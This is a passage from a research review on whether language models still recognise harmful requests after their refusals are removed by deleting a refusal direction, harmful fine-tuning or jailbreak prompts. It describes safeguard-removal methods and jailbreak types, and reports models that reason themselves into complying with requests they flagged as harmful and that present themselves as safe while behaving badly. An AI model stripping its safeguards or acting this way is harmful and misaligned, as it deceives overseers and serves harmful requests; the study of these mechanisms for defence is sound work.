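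In another respect, steering is weaker than deletion. Zhao and colleagues steered at one layer at a time, and later layers can undo such a change. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* reports that the effect of adding the harm direction at layer 10 disappeared before the model produced its output. The effect of deletion at every layer doesn't fade in this way. A model might therefore still call harmful requests harmful under steering but not after deletion, or the reverse.

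### Three models before and after deletion

In a single-author preprint, Reblitz-Richardson tested models after removing their refusal direction. He computed the direction by the usual subtraction of averages, then changed the weights of one layer so that the layer could no longer add anything along that direction. He chose the layer separately for each model after trying several depths.

Before and after the edit, he measured how often the model refused harmful requests it hadn't seen. He also trained probes to detect moral content in the activations, and gave the model 48 scenarios in which it had to choose between moral judgments.

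| Model | Refusal rate, before and after | Probe accuracy, before and after | Moral judgment accuracy, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3 7B | 57.5%, 0% | 100%, 100% | 0.75, 0.79 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 100%, 0% | 100%, 100% | 0.875, 0.812 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90%, 47.5% | 100%, 100% | 0.75, 0.604 |

Deleting the refusal direction made OLMo and Qwen stop refusing altogether but barely changed their moral judgment. OLMo judged two more scenarios correctly than before, and Qwen three fewer. Deleting random directions produced changes of a similar size, so these differences are weak evidence that removing the refusal direction affected the models' judgment.

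After its refusal direction was deleted, Llama judged seven fewer of the 48 scenarios correctly, and its accuracy fell to 0.604. When Reblitz-Richardson instead deleted random directions with edits of the same size, accuracy averaged 0.747 and varied by only about 0.007, so the drop to 0.604 is far outside that range. The size of the drop is uncertain because there were only 48 scenarios, and his 95% interval for it runs from 0.06 to 0.25.

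Qwen is the most informative of the three models about what happens when refusals are removed completely, because it refused every harmful request before the edit and none after it. OLMo refused only a little over half before the edit. Llama's refusals were far from completely removed, since it still refused almost half of the requests after the edit, but it lost some of its moral judgment even without losing most of its refusals.

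The perfect probe scores add little evidence, because accuracy was already at its maximum before the edit and Reblitz-Richardson trained new probes after it. Llama's probes scored 100% even though its judgments had worsened.

The results also depend on how one deletes the direction. In another experiment on OLMo, Reblitz-Richardson left the weights alone and removed the refusal direction from the activations at layer 16 while the model was writing. Refusals of harmful requests rose from 62% to 78%. Of 100 requests, the model newly refused 33 and newly complied with 17, while deleting random directions changed none of its decisions. Accuracy on 120 moral questions hardly changed, from 0.742 to 0.750. This shows that moral judgment can survive a change that strongly disturbs refusal, but because the model refused more than before, the experiment doesn't show whether moral judgment survives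 when a model stops refusing.

In the same experiment, deleting a direction associated with moral judgment raised refusals to 74%. Twelve requests went from compliance to refusal and none went the other way. If refusal in OLMo depended on a moral judgment against the request, we would expect the deletion to reduce refusals. Reblitz-Richardson doesn't claim to know why they increased. The direction may lie close to whatever controls refusal.

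No comparable test exists for GPT-OSS-20B, because deleting a single direction didn't remove its refusals. Deleting one candidate direction changed 4% of them, and deleting another changed none. Deleting a third stopped 88%, but only by making the output incoherent.

### Why did Llama's moral judgment fall?

Llama's drop in accuracy seems to come from deleting the refusal direction specifically, not from general damage. Deleting random directions left its accuracy near 0.74, even at twice the strength of the original edit, and deleting a direction related to the assistant's persona left it at 0.75. Llama's judgment also began to worsen before its refusals declined. With the edit at half strength, it judged four fewer scenarios correctly but still refused 90% of harmful requests. The loss of judgment therefore can't be a consequence of the loss of refusals, and the deleted direction must itself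 carry something that Llama uses for moral judgment.

Reblitz-Richardson's explanation is that refusal depends on different information in different models. To study this, he used matched pairs of requests, such as one for help embezzling an employer's money and one for help managing it honestly. He copied parts of the activations from the model's run on one request into its run on the other, and measured how much this changed the model's internal signals for refusal and for moral judgment.

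In OLMo, copying only 16 directions for moral content reproduced 66% of the full effect on judgment but only 24% of the full effect on refusal. Adding moral directions beyond the first three increased the effect on judgment but not on refusal. Copying a single harm direction reproduced 33% of the effect on refusal. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that refusal in OLMo depends on a fairly narrow signal of harm, while moral judgment uses much more of what the model represents about right and wrong.

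In Llama, by contrast, copying the moral part at layer 12 reproduced 85% of the effect on refusal and 79% of the effect on judgment, while copying the harm direction alone reproduced 59% of the effect on refusal. Llama also seems to determine whether to refuse before layer 16, since removing harmful content at that layer no longer reliably lowered its refusal signal. On this account, Llama's refusal direction contains moral content because its refusals depend on that content early on, so deleting the direction damages both refusal and moral judgment, whereas in OLMo the deletion removes only the result of a narrower check and doesn't affect moral judgment.

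The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. At layer 12, the corresponding figures for OLMo were 43% for refusal and 53% for judgment, which isn't a large gap. Even in the main experiment on OLMo, the 95% interval for the difference between refusal and judgment includes zero. Reblitz-Richardson estimates that he would need about 140 pairs of requests to resolve the difference, and he had 42. The result for Qwen was indeterminate, although its refusals were as easy to remove as OLMo's. The models also differ in size, training data and architecture. He acknowledges that he found only a correlation between what refusal depends on and how cleanly it can be removed.

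A simpler explanation is that the direction he deleted from Llama was a poor estimate of the one that controls refusal. That would explain why almost half the refusals survived and why judgment got worse first. Deleting a better estimate might remove more refusals and damage judgment less. It might also damage judgment more, if refusal and moral judgment share so much in Llama. Testing several deletions that remove refusals to different degrees would help distinguish these possibilities.

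Llama also shows that the cosine between two directions can be a poor guide to what happens when one of them is deleted. Reblitz-Richardson measured the cosine between the refusal and moral judgment directions at the token where the model decides how to respond, and found 0.32 in Qwen, 0.10 in OLMo and 0.08 in Llama. If a lower cosine meant less disruption, deleting the refusal direction would have disturbed Llama's judgment the least, but it did not.

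### Judging scenarios and classifying requests

The scenario test measures moral judgment, which is related to harm recognition but is a different ability. In a moral scenario, the model judges whether something a person did was right. Returning extra change to a shopkeeper is typical of the kind of material Reblitz-Richardson used to study moral content. A request often describes no act, so the model has to work out what the user might do with the answer to recognize that the request is harmful. Recognizing that a request about killing a Python process is harmless mostly requires knowing what the words mean.

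Reblitz-Richardson's measurements suggest that recognizing harmful requests and judging scenarios are partly separate abilities. In GPT-OSS, most of the harm direction lay outside the directions for moral content, although the overlap was larger in OLMo. A model could therefore get worse at recognizing harmful requests and still judge scenarios well, or do worse on the scenarios, as Llama did, and still classify requests correctly.

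This is a problem for the OLMo result in particular. If refusal in OLMo depends on a harm signal rather than on wider moral content, then deleting the refusal direction is more likely to disturb that signal than anything else, and a test of moral judgment could easily miss the damage. But the deletion doesn't necessarily remove the signal that refusal depends on, so the signal may well survive in the earlier layers and at the tokens of the request. We can't determine from the scenario test whether it does.

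Moral comprehension and compliance were also only weakly related in OLMo before any edit, so it isn't surprising that one could change without the other. The model complied with 77% of borderline requests when it understood their moral content and 73% when it did not.

### Does the refusal direction represent harm?

If the refusal direction represents harm itself, deleting it should make harmful requests seem harmless to the model. In *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training*, Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024) call the direction a linear predictor of harmfulness and write that removing it makes malicious prompts look more benign. Arditi and colleagues leave open what the direction represents, and cite two earlier teams who argued that models represent harmfulness and refusal along different directions.

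The direction does predict harmfulness, as Yu and colleagues say, but this is weak evidence about what it represents. They computed it by subtracting the average activations for 500 harmless instructions from those for 500 harmful ones, so it is bound to separate the two groups to some extent. Chat models also refuse most plainly harmful requests and accept most harmless ones, so a direction that represented only refusal would also predict harmfulness. Yu and colleagues' main evidence is that jailbreak prompts shift activations in the opposite direction, toward those of harmless requests. Zhao and colleagues reply that the jailbreak prompts may resemble harmless requests only because the model accepts both.

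Part of the disagreement may come from a difference in the edits. Arditi and colleagues set the component along r to zero. Yu and colleagues set it to the average for harmless requests, because in early experiments they found that setting it to zero made their models perform noticeably worse. If that average is m, the new harm reading is

h·x' = h·x − c(r·x − m)

If h·x = 4 and r·x = 5 as before, and m = −1, this edit lowers the harm reading to 3.4 when c = 0.1 and to −0.8 when c = 0.8, compared with 3.5 and 0 under plain deletion. It lowers the reading further than plain deletion does whenever c is positive and harmless requests have a negative average along r. It also makes the request match an average harmless one along r, so "more benign" is a natural description of the result, at least along that direction.

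Yu and colleagues propose a defense that provides some of the better evidence that information about harm survives the removal of the refusal direction. They train a model to refuse harmful requests while they remove the refusal component from its activations. In three models, this training made several kinds of jailbreak less effective and preserved general abilities. If the removal had erased everything that distinguishes harmful requests, the model would have had no way to learn when to refuse. They describe the training as teaching the model to judge safety without its most salient cue, which implies that other cues remain.

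This result doesn't show that a model without this training would recognize harm after the edit, because the training may have taught the model to use information it previously ignored. Yu and colleagues also removed the component only from harmful requests during training, so the model might partly have learned to detect the edit. But the result is hard to reconcile with the strong claim that a model has no way to recognize harm once the refusal direction is gone.

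Evidence from sparse autoencoders also fits the view that recognition comes before refusal. *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that refusal-related features were most active at the template tokens after the request, and that their activity dropped sharply when the researchers left those tokens out. The paper suggests that harmful words earlier in the prompt activate these features later. According to Zhao and colleagues, the same work found separate features for harmfulness, but many of them responded to particular dangerous words, which may not amount to recognizing harm.

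The refusal direction probably represents something close to the decision to refuse, with some harm or moral content mixed in. The amount of that content may vary between models, which would explain why Qwen's moral judgment survived the deletion and Llama's got worse. This explanation doesn't require the direction to be the model's only representation of harm.

### Asking the edited model directly

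The most obvious test is to delete the refusal direction and ask the model, "Is this request harmful?" Few if any results from this test seem to have been published, although people who make and share edited models may well have tried it informally. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (2026) notes that harm recognition has been studied less than refusal, and lists as an open question whether the harm signal stays the same across different models and changes to their safety training.

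Orgad and colleagues ran the closest published test, but they removed the weights for writing harmful answers rather than the refusal direction. The models could still recognize harmful requests, but they sometimes refused even when the researchers only asked them to classify a request or explain its risks. A model without its refusal direction should be easier to question, since it is less likely to decline.

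Researchers would learn the most by asking the question about requests that the original model refused and the edited model carries out. If Yu and colleagues are right, the edited model should tend to call these requests harmless, but if Zhao and colleagues are right, it should call them harmful in one conversation and carry them out in another. Llama would be particularly good to test because its worse moral judgment could mean that it also recognizes fewer harmful requests, or only that it has become worse at judging stories about other people.

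## Does a model still judge requests harmful after harmful fine-tuning?

No formula defines what harmful fine-tuning removes from a model, so researchers have to train a model until it carries out harmful requests, then measure whether it still distinguishes them from harmless ones. So far they have mostly done this by reading the model's activations, and have rarely asked the model whether a request is harmful.

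### The harmfulness score barely changes

Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned models on 50 to 400 harmful requests paired with complying answers. They generated the answers with the model itself, subtracting the refusal direction as it responded. After the training, the model accepted harmful requests that it hadn't seen before. The researchers scored the harmfulness of these requests by comparing the activations at each request's last token with the averages for harmful and harmless requests. The scores hardly changed, even with 400 examples, and the activations stayed on the harmful side while the model complied.

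Zhao and colleagues propose using this score as a filter to catch harmful requests before a model answers, and the filter would have kept working after the fine-tuning. They limit the claim to the narrow kind of training they tested, which seems wise. The model wrote its own training answers, so it had little to learn from them except not to refuse. Harmful answers from other writers would also introduce new style and content, and training on them could change the model more.

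They ran a similar check on refusal at the last token of the template, where activations mainly separate requests by whether the model will refuse. They compared the average activations for harmless requests with those for harmful requests that the fine-tuned model now accepted. Adding the difference to the activations for harmless requests still produced refusals at a high rate, close to that of the original refusal direction, though the effect weakened slightly as the number of training examples grew. The model accepted both groups, so this difference should have had little to do with refusal if activations at this token reflected only the coming decision.

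So the activations for a harmful request still contain something that can cause refusal, but the model complies, perhaps because fine-tuning leaves the signal in place but makes it too weak. In their main steering experiments, Zhao and colleagues add a direction to every token of the request, which may push a model much harder than a harmful request does by itself.

### Can a probe still separate the requests?

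Probes provide a second kind of evidence. Researchers usually report their results as an AUC (area under the curve), which is the chance that a probe scores a randomly chosen harmful request higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Suppose a probe scores three harmful requests 9, 7 and 4, and two harmless ones 5 and 2. The harmful request scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, all except 4 against 5, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

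*Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* tests three models that can write code. Training them on 300 harmful examples raised their attack success rates on requests for harmful code from 8%, 25% and 31% to 98%, 97% and 97%. The paper then measures how well probes separate 300 harmful cybersecurity requests from 300 harmless ones. The probes' AUC stayed above 0.97 in the late layers of all three fine-tuned models, and across the layers it closely followed that of the original models.

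The study trained a new probe on each version of each model. Such a probe can find information about whether a request is harmful even if fine-tuning has moved it to where later layers don't use it, so the result doesn't show that the model still uses it. The paper says it can't prove the original safety mechanism is unchanged.

A stricter test applies the original model's probe, unchanged, to the fine-tuned model. In *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran this test on six chat models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. Training on 100 harmful examples lowered each model's refusal rate on harmful requests from at least 91% to at most 6%. The original probe's AUC ranged from 0.75 to 0.995 across 72 measurements, covering several layers and three training runs per model. A simple classifier based only on which words a request contained had an AUC of about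 0.84, and the probe scored higher in 67 of the 72 measurements.

These AUCs may be somewhat inflated because Lee and colleagues trained and tested the probe on the same requests, using the original model's activations for training and the fine-tuned model's for testing. The probe could have learned features of those particular requests as well as features of harm. In Llama-3.1-8B, for example, its AUC after fine-tuning reached 0.997, while probes on the original model scored between 0.958 and 0.973 on requests they hadn't seen.

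The old probe's cutoff, the score above which it classifies a request as harmful, held up much worse, with an accuracy of at most 60% in 49 of the 72 cases. A probe can keep a good AUC even when its cutoff has become useless. In the example above, a cutoff of 6 classifies four of the five requests correctly. If fine-tuning lowers every score by 4, the harmful requests score 5, 3 and 0 and the harmless ones 1 and −2. The AUC is still 0.83, but no request reaches the cutoff, so the probe classifies all five as harmless. Lee and colleagues found that the old cutoff did worse the further the scores had moved.

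They tried to fix this by resetting the cutoff using only harmless requests. In four of the models, accuracy then ranged from 45% to 97%. The lowest score was well below the 67% that a probe would have gotten by calling every request harmful, since two thirds of the test requests were harmful.

The failure of the cutoff matters because recognizing harm can mean either ranking requests by harmfulness or treating the harmful ones as harmful. If the rest of the model applies something like a fixed cutoff to its harm signal, a shift of this kind could leave it ranking requests correctly but treating none of them as harmful. The AUC wouldn't show this loss, but asking the model directly whether a request is harmful might.

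Lee and colleagues also probed three base models that some of the chat models were built from. The base models had no safety training, but the probes separated harmful from harmless requests almost as well, with AUCs of 0.907 to 0.944, compared with 0.946 to 0.976 for the chat versions. Lee and colleagues conclude that the surviving separation comes from pretraining. A model can apparently acquire this separation without learning to refuse, so it is less surprising that harmful fine-tuning leaves it intact. A high AUC after fine-tuning is therefore poor evidence that anything from safety training has survived.

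### How fine-tuning differs from deletion

Deleting the refusal direction erases any information about a harmful request that the model represents along it. After fine-tuning, however, some of the refusal signal seems to remain at the end of the template, which suggests that fine-tuning may act later than deletion, by changing the signal's effects.

One experiment in *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* fits this account well. After Qwen2.5-Coder-7B was trained on harmful examples about code, it still tended to open its replies to harmful requests with a refusal. For 83 of 110 such requests, it began to refuse and then produced harmful content. But when five models were trained on general harmful examples instead, their probability of opening with a refusal fell from 0.52–0.92 to 0.03–0.07. So refusal can fail at the first word or well after it, and the first-tokens hypothesis describes only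 failures at the first word.

Fine-tuning also changes how models represent harm, which an effect confined to the last step wouldn't do. In the same five models, the direction separating harmful from harmless requests turned by an average of 54.4 degrees, and by 72 degrees in Llama-3.2-3B. If the gap between the two groups keeps its length but turns by an angle θ, the old direction picks up only cos θ of it:

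cos 54.4° ≈ 0.58, cos 72° ≈ 0.31

The old direction would then capture a little over half of the original gap on average, and less than a third in Llama-3.2-3B. That could explain why an old probe sometimes works nearly perfectly and sometimes only moderately well. But ordinary instruction fine-tuning also caused a large turn in OLMo-3, so large turns aren't specific to harmful training.

The study also tracked neurons whose activity had marked harmful requests in the original models. After harmful fine-tuning, between 43.7% and 55.2% of them were less active. The paper calls this extensive suppression, but random drift in both directions would also make about half of them less active.

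Harmful fine-tuning and deleting refusal directions may affect how models treat harmless requests differently. When Young deleted refusal directions, refusals of harmless requests nearly always fell along with refusals of harmful ones. In *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing*, the five fine-tuned models complied with about 95% of requests for malicious code, but their full refusals of XSTest's safe requests rose from an average of 4.3% to 59.0%. If training had simply switched refusal off, that rate should have fallen. The training may have disturbed the models' judgment, or the model grading the replies may have counted some other kind of bad answer as a refusal. The result is odd enough that it should be replicated before anyone relies on it.

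The choice of edited model therefore matters when comparing with jailbreak prompts. Deleting the refusal direction from a model prevents harmful requests from producing any activation along it. After fine-tuning, a harmful request may still produce activation along that direction, even though the model complies. The evidence suggests that both kinds of model still distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones at the last token of the request, though there is less evidence for models with the direction deleted.

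More training might eventually erode recognition. Zhao and colleagues saw no clear decline between 50 and 400 examples, and neither of the other two studies of harmful fine-tuning used more than 300. All three studies trained models only to answer harmful requests. Training them to call those requests harmless would target recognition much more directly.

### Losing refusals through harmless training

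Training on harmless data can also weaken refusal, and there too the harm signal seems to change less than the behavior. In *DataShield*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) compared Llama-3-8B before and after harmless fine-tuning, measuring how far the activations for harmful requests extended along a harm direction and a compliance direction. The compliance direction is the difference between the average activations for answers that comply and answers that refuse.

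After the training, the compliance score rose considerably and the harm score rose very slightly. Zhang and colleagues define their harm direction as the harmless average minus the harmful one, so the rise means that the model represents requests as slightly more harmless. They acknowledge that this score can't show whether the model now classifies harmful requests as harmless overall, so they also plotted the activations along the two directions in which they varied most. Harmful and harmless requests were clearly separated both before and after training, from which Zhang and colleagues conclude that the model can still distinguish the two and has mainly become more compliant. This separation is weaker evidence than an old probe that still works, because the plot's axes are recomputed for each model, just as a new probe is retrained.

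It is easier to tell whether a model recognizes harm when it reasons in writing before it answers, because one can read whether it mentions the harm. *Self-Jailbreaking* (Yong and Bach, 2025) studied reasoning models made by further training safety-trained chat models on mathematics, science or programming. The original chat models gave harmful answers to fewer than 5% of the 313 harmful requests in StrongREJECT, a standard test set. The reasoning models did so for between 60% and 95% of the requests, although the additional training had nothing to do with harm.

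In 20% to 60% of these successes, the model's written reasoning included an argument for complying that the user hadn't given. For example, when asked for a plan to steal credit card details from a shop's customers, one model supposed that the user might be a security professional testing the shop's defenses, then helped. Yong and Bach call this self-jailbreaking. One of the models, s1.1, did this after training on only 1,000 examples, and they found none of the arguments it usually gave for complying in that data.

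In more than 85% of self-jailbreaking cases, the model's reasoning first correctly identified the request as harmful or illegal. This is the most direct evidence that a model can identify a request as harmful and then carry it out in the same reply.

A model's judgment that a request is harmful may weaken as it reasons. Yong and Bach tracked s1.1's activations sentence by sentence as it worked through a harmful request. They report that its representation of harm weakened after sentences such as "Maybe the user is just curious", while its tendency to comply grew. This was a single example, but in a steering test they also found that strengthening the harm representation just after such a sentence could restore refusals, so the weakening probably contributes to the compliance.

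Self-jailbreaking therefore falls short of the limiting case. The wording of the request stays the same, which was supposed to rule out disguise as the reason for compliance, but the model adds an innocent context itself and may represent the request as less harmful by the time it answers. Whether such a model recognizes harm therefore depends on when one checks. The other 40% to 80% of harmful answers came without any such argument, and the general rise in compliance may be enough to explain them.

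### Asking fine-tuned models about harm

Yong and Bach also asked the reasoning models whether each StrongREJECT request was safe or unsafe. Each model correctly answered "unsafe" for 95% to 99% of the requests. The models had therefore not come to regard harmful requests as acceptable, but the set contains no harmless requests, so the test doesn't measure how well they distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones.

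Models trained on narrow kinds of bad advice give less consistent answers. In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) trained copies of Qwen 2.5 32B on six kinds of material, including insecure code and risky financial advice, then had them rate answers for harmfulness from 1 to 5. The models rated harmful answers too low and harmless ones too high, whether the answers were their own or other models'. These errors could come from a damaged sense of harm or from a tendency to give middling ratings, since a rater that gave every answer a 3 would make the same errors. Weckauff and colleagues say they can't distinguish the two explanations without further tests.

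Each model chose whether to describe itself as an aligned or a misaligned AI system. The copies trained on bad financial, medical or sports advice chose the misaligned description in 96% to 100% of runs, while those trained on insecure code, security advice or legal advice always chose the aligned one. Yet all six often behaved badly. The worst of ten answers was harmful for 65% to 97% of questions.

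The insecure-code model also rarely identified its harmful answers as its own. When it had to pick its own answer from a pair, it chose correctly 97% of the time if that answer was harmless and only 14% of the time if it was harmful. Probably it could still tell which answers were harmful and associated itself with the better one, because its choices shouldn't have depended so strongly on harm if it had lost that ability entirely. Its answers about itself therefore reflect the character it presents as well as what it recognizes, and someone who took them at face value would conclude that it was safe.

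These models judged answers and described themselves rather than judging requests, and their training did more than teach them to comply. Almost all the evidence that models still recognize harm after plain harmful fine-tuning removes their refusals comes from their activations. The evidence from models' own answers comes from models that lost their refusals in other ways or never lost them.

### Removing harmful answers instead of refusals

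Some of the best evidence from models' answers comes from the reverse experiment, in which Orgad and colleagues removed a model's ability to write harmful answers, rather than its refusals, and tested whether it still recognized harm.

They found the relevant weights by collecting harmful answers from a jailbroken copy of each model and giving each weight a score:

score = weight × slope of the loss with respect to that weight

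The loss is high when the model assigns the harmful answer a low probability. Setting a weight to zero changes the loss by roughly minus the weight's score. If a weight is 0.5 and the slope is −0.2, the score is 0.5 × −0.2 = −0.1, so removing the weight raises the loss by about 0.1 and makes the harmful answer less likely. Orgad and colleagues set the weights with the most negative scores to zero, but kept those that also mattered for ordinary instructions.

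They then tested four abilities: writing harmful answers, refusing, explaining why a request is harmful, and picking out the harmful request in a pair where the other was harmless. The ability to write harmful answers fell sharply, while the other three largely survived. The edited models often refused even to explain or classify, so the researchers wrote the opening words of some replies for them. Those results therefore show what the models could do once they were pushed past refusal.

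When Orgad and colleagues instead removed the weights for refusal, the models could still write harmful answers. Since refusing and writing harmful answers can each fail while the other survives, they must depend at least partly on different weights. If only one had failed alone, it might just have been the more fragile of the two. The weights for all four abilities overlapped little.

Writing harmful answers also seems to be organized differently from recognizing harm. Removing the weights that mattered for writing malware also reduced hate speech and instructions for physical harm, so different kinds of harmful answer share some weights. The harmfulness directions that Zhao and colleagues measured vary more from one kind of harm to another. The two abilities may also become distinct at different stages of training. Base models already separate harmful from harmless requests, but the weights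 for harmful answers were distinct from those for general abilities mainly in models with safety training. In OLMo-3, a separation that didn't depend on refusal appeared only once preference training began.

Fine-tuning later brought back harmful answers, but some of the retrained models produced text with the layout and tone of harmful instructions and nothing a reader could act on.

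## Do jailbreak prompts leave the same traces as refusal removal?

After refusal removal, a model carries out plainly worded harmful requests, but the evidence so far suggests that its activations at the end of the request still mark the request as harmful. A jailbreak prompt changes the text, not the model's weights. If the prompt works only by suppressing refusal, it should leave the same traces in the activations, but if it works by making the request seem harmless, those activations should change too.

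### Four combinations of scores

The harmfulness score is read at the end of the request and the refusal score at the end of the template, and each can be high or low.

| Harmfulness score | Refusal score | Expected response | Typical case |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | Refusal | A plain harmful request to an ordinary chat model |
| High | Low | Compliance | Refusal removal, or a jailbreak that only suppresses refusal |
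| Low | Low | Compliance | A harmless request, or a jailbreak that changes the judgment of harm |
| Low | High | Refusal | A harmless request that the model refuses by mistake |

Suppose a plain harmful request has a harmfulness score of 0.10 and a refusal score of 0.08. One jailbreak changes the scores to 0.09 and −0.12, and another changes them to −0.05 and −0.11. The model complies both times with nearly the same refusal score, so only the harmfulness scores show that the second jailbreak changed how the model represents the request.

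Refusal removal shows that a model can comply with a request while still recognizing it as harmful, but it doesn't show that any particular jailbreak works that way. A jailbreak may instead keep the model from recognizing the harm, so each one needs its own measurement. Even if a jailbroken model has the same harm-recognition and refusal scores as an edited model, the jailbreak may have lowered the refusal score through a different mechanism.

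### Edited models differ among themselves

The comparison with refusal removal also needs a reliable standard, but different removal methods affect a model's stated judgments differently. In *Behind Harmful Compliance*, Kabir and Tiganj (2026) removed refusals from Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B in three ways: deleting the refusal direction, fine-tuning on 64 harmful requests with harmful answers, and reinforcement learning, in which the model wrote its own answers to 64 harmful requests and a second model rewarded the most harmful ones. All the edited models then gave answers that scored close to the maximum on a five-point harmfulness scale.

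Kabir and Tiganj also asked the edited models directly about harmful requests, which few researchers have done. They asked whether each request violated safety policies, whether a safe assistant should refuse it, and whether it sought usable harmful guidance.

| Method of removal | Qwen2.5-7B's judgments | Llama-3.1-8B's judgments |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting the refusal direction | Partly weakened | Close to the original model's |
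| Harmful fine-tuning | Collapsed | Collapsed |
| Harmful reinforcement learning | Close to the original model's | Close to the original model's |

Reblitz-Richardson found that deleting the direction made Llama-3.1-8B worse at judging moral scenarios, which might have meant that it also recognized fewer harmful requests. Kabir and Tiganj's Llama still labeled harmful requests as harmful after deletion, so the loss may be limited to moral scenarios. But the two edits differed, and Reblitz-Richardson's left almost half of the refusals in place. Qwen also showed the opposite pattern, since its moral judgment held up after Reblitz-Richardson's edit but its judgments of requests weakened after Kabir and Tiganj's. With only two models and two different edits, it's hard to say which model's recognition of harm is more robust.

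This test used only harmful requests, so the good results are weaker evidence than they look. The collapse after fine-tuning is also ambiguous, because Zhao and colleagues found that harmful fine-tuning barely changed the harmfulness score. A fine-tuned model may still distinguish harmful from harmless requests in its activations but give the wrong answer when asked.

Kabir and Tiganj then told the models to reflect on safety standards before answering. In the models trained by reinforcement learning, this lowered the average harmfulness of answers from 5.0 to 1.0 for Qwen and from 5.0 to 2.7 for Llama. The fine-tuned Qwen's average fell only from 4.8 to 4.1, but the fine-tuned Llama's fell from 4.9 to 2.5, slightly more than the drop in the Llama trained by reinforcement learning. Kabir and Tiganj describe the fine-tuned models as barely responsive, which is true only of Qwen. The Llama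 result suggests that a model can still react to a reminder about safety after its stated judgments have collapsed.

A jailbreak that leaves recognition of harm intact should therefore resemble some edited models more than others. A fine-tuned model is a reasonable comparison for activations at the end of the request but a poor one for stated judgments, for which a model trained by harmful reinforcement learning is better.

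### Suffixes, templates and persuasion

Zhao and colleagues measured both scores for three types of jailbreak: adversarial suffixes added to the request, templates that place the request inside a longer text, and persuasive rewordings of the request.

Jailbreak suffixes and templates generally made the refusal score negative, but the harmfulness score stayed high for some of the prompts. Persuasion prompts made the harmfulness score negative in some cases. This suggests that suffixes and templates can work like refusal removal, and that persuasion can change how the model represents the request.

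The detection rates of Latent Guard, a filter built by Zhao and colleagues, give a rough idea of how often each happens. Latent Guard labels a prompt harmful if its harmfulness score is above zero. The researchers tested it on prompts that had already jailbroken the model, so the rate is the share of successful jailbreaks for which the model's activations were still closer to the harmful average. If jailbreaks succeeded only by making requests look harmless, the rates should be near zero. The last column shows the rates for harmful requests that the models accepted without a jailbreak.

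| Model | Suffixes | Templates | Persuasion | No jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 100.0% | 100.0% | 41.6% | 93.9% |
| Llama 3 8B | 91.0% | 100.0% | 65.0% | 59.3% |
| Qwen2 7B | 100.0% | 53.5% | 75.0% | 54.6% |

In all three models, the suffix results fit the account that jailbreaks suppress refusal but not recognition of harm. Persuasive prompts seem to stop the models from recognizing harm in some requests and only from refusing others, since between 25% and 58% of the successful ones had harmfulness scores below zero.

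Jailbreak templates don't consistently fit either description. If they only suppressed refusal, Latent Guard should catch nearly all of them in every model. It does in the two Llamas, but in Qwen2 it catches barely half. The harm in those prompts was still detectable, since Llama Guard 3, a separate model trained to classify requests, caught 91.4% of them. So either the templates weaken Qwen2's recognition of harm, or Latent Guard's score measures that recognition badly.

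The last column makes the second explanation more plausible. Latent Guard caught only 54.6% of the harmful requests that Qwen2 accepted without a jailbreak, almost the same share as with templates. It caught persuasion prompts more often than plain requests in Qwen2 and Llama 3, and much less often only in Llama 2. The plain requests are an imperfect baseline because many came from SORRY-Bench, which covers kinds of harm that are scarce in the collections behind most of the harmful average. Even so, only the Llama 2 results give good support to the idea that templates defeat refusal while persuasion defeats recognition.

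Llama Guard 3, a separate classifier, detected 0% of the persuasive prompts that worked on Llama 2, 6.8% of those that worked on Llama 3 and 17.8% of those that worked on Qwen2. Latent Guard, which uses the models' own activations, classified far more of them as harmful. It also correctly classified 78.5% to 100% of the harmless requests that the models had refused by mistake, so it wasn't labeling everything harmful.

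### Does the score follow harm or wording?

But those harmless requests were plain questions. Zhao and colleagues don't report how Latent Guard classifies a harmless request with a suffix attached or inside a jailbreak template. If a strange template by itself pushes the score above zero, a detection rate of 100% is weak evidence that the model recognized the request inside it as harmful.

Wording is another problem because Wang and colleagues found that their probes relied on typical phrasing and alarming words. Suffixes and templates leave the words of the request in place, while persuasion replaces many of them. A detector that responded only to dangerous words would catch suffixes easily and miss many persuasive prompts, which is roughly the pattern in the table. The harmfulness score isn't a trained probe, but it could depend on the same cues.

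A preregistered experiment by Kwon provides some evidence against this objection. Kwon sorted requests by whether they were harmful and whether they contained an alarming word, with 120 requests in each of the four groups. In a statistical model of the refusals, harmful content multiplied the odds of refusal by about 167, and an alarming word by about 9. The first figure is imprecise because the language model refused every harmful request, with or without an alarming word, so the results put no upper limit on the effect. But content clearly mattered more than vocabulary. The experiment measured refusal in one small model, so it makes the objection less likely but doesn't rule it out for the harmfulness score.

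A better test puts a harmful request and a closely matched harmless one into the same jailbreak. In *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026) did this with roleplay prompts, which surround a request with a character, a scenario and instructions for the reply. For each harmful request, they wrote a harmless one with the same topic, grammatical form and type of output, then put both into the same four roleplay prompts.

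They subtracted the average activations for the harmless requests from those for the harmful ones, first without the roleplay and then with it. The first difference, r, is the reference. They measured how much of it survived in the second difference, d:

share that survives = (d·r) / (r·r)

Suppose the original difference at the request is r = (4, 0) and roleplay changes it to d = (3, 2). Then (d·r)/(r·r) = 12/16, so 0.75 of the original difference remains. If the original difference at the start of the reply is r = (5, 0) and roleplay changes it to d = (1, 1), only 5/25 = 0.2 remains.

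Chowdhury and colleagues found this kind of pattern across three model families and two collections of harmful requests. When roleplay overcame a refusal, the difference stayed strong at the request but weakened at the tokens that introduce the reply. Where they could compare, it was weaker when the model stopped refusing than when it kept refusing. Refusals came back when they reversed selected changes that roleplay had made to the activations, so those changes influence the model's behavior.

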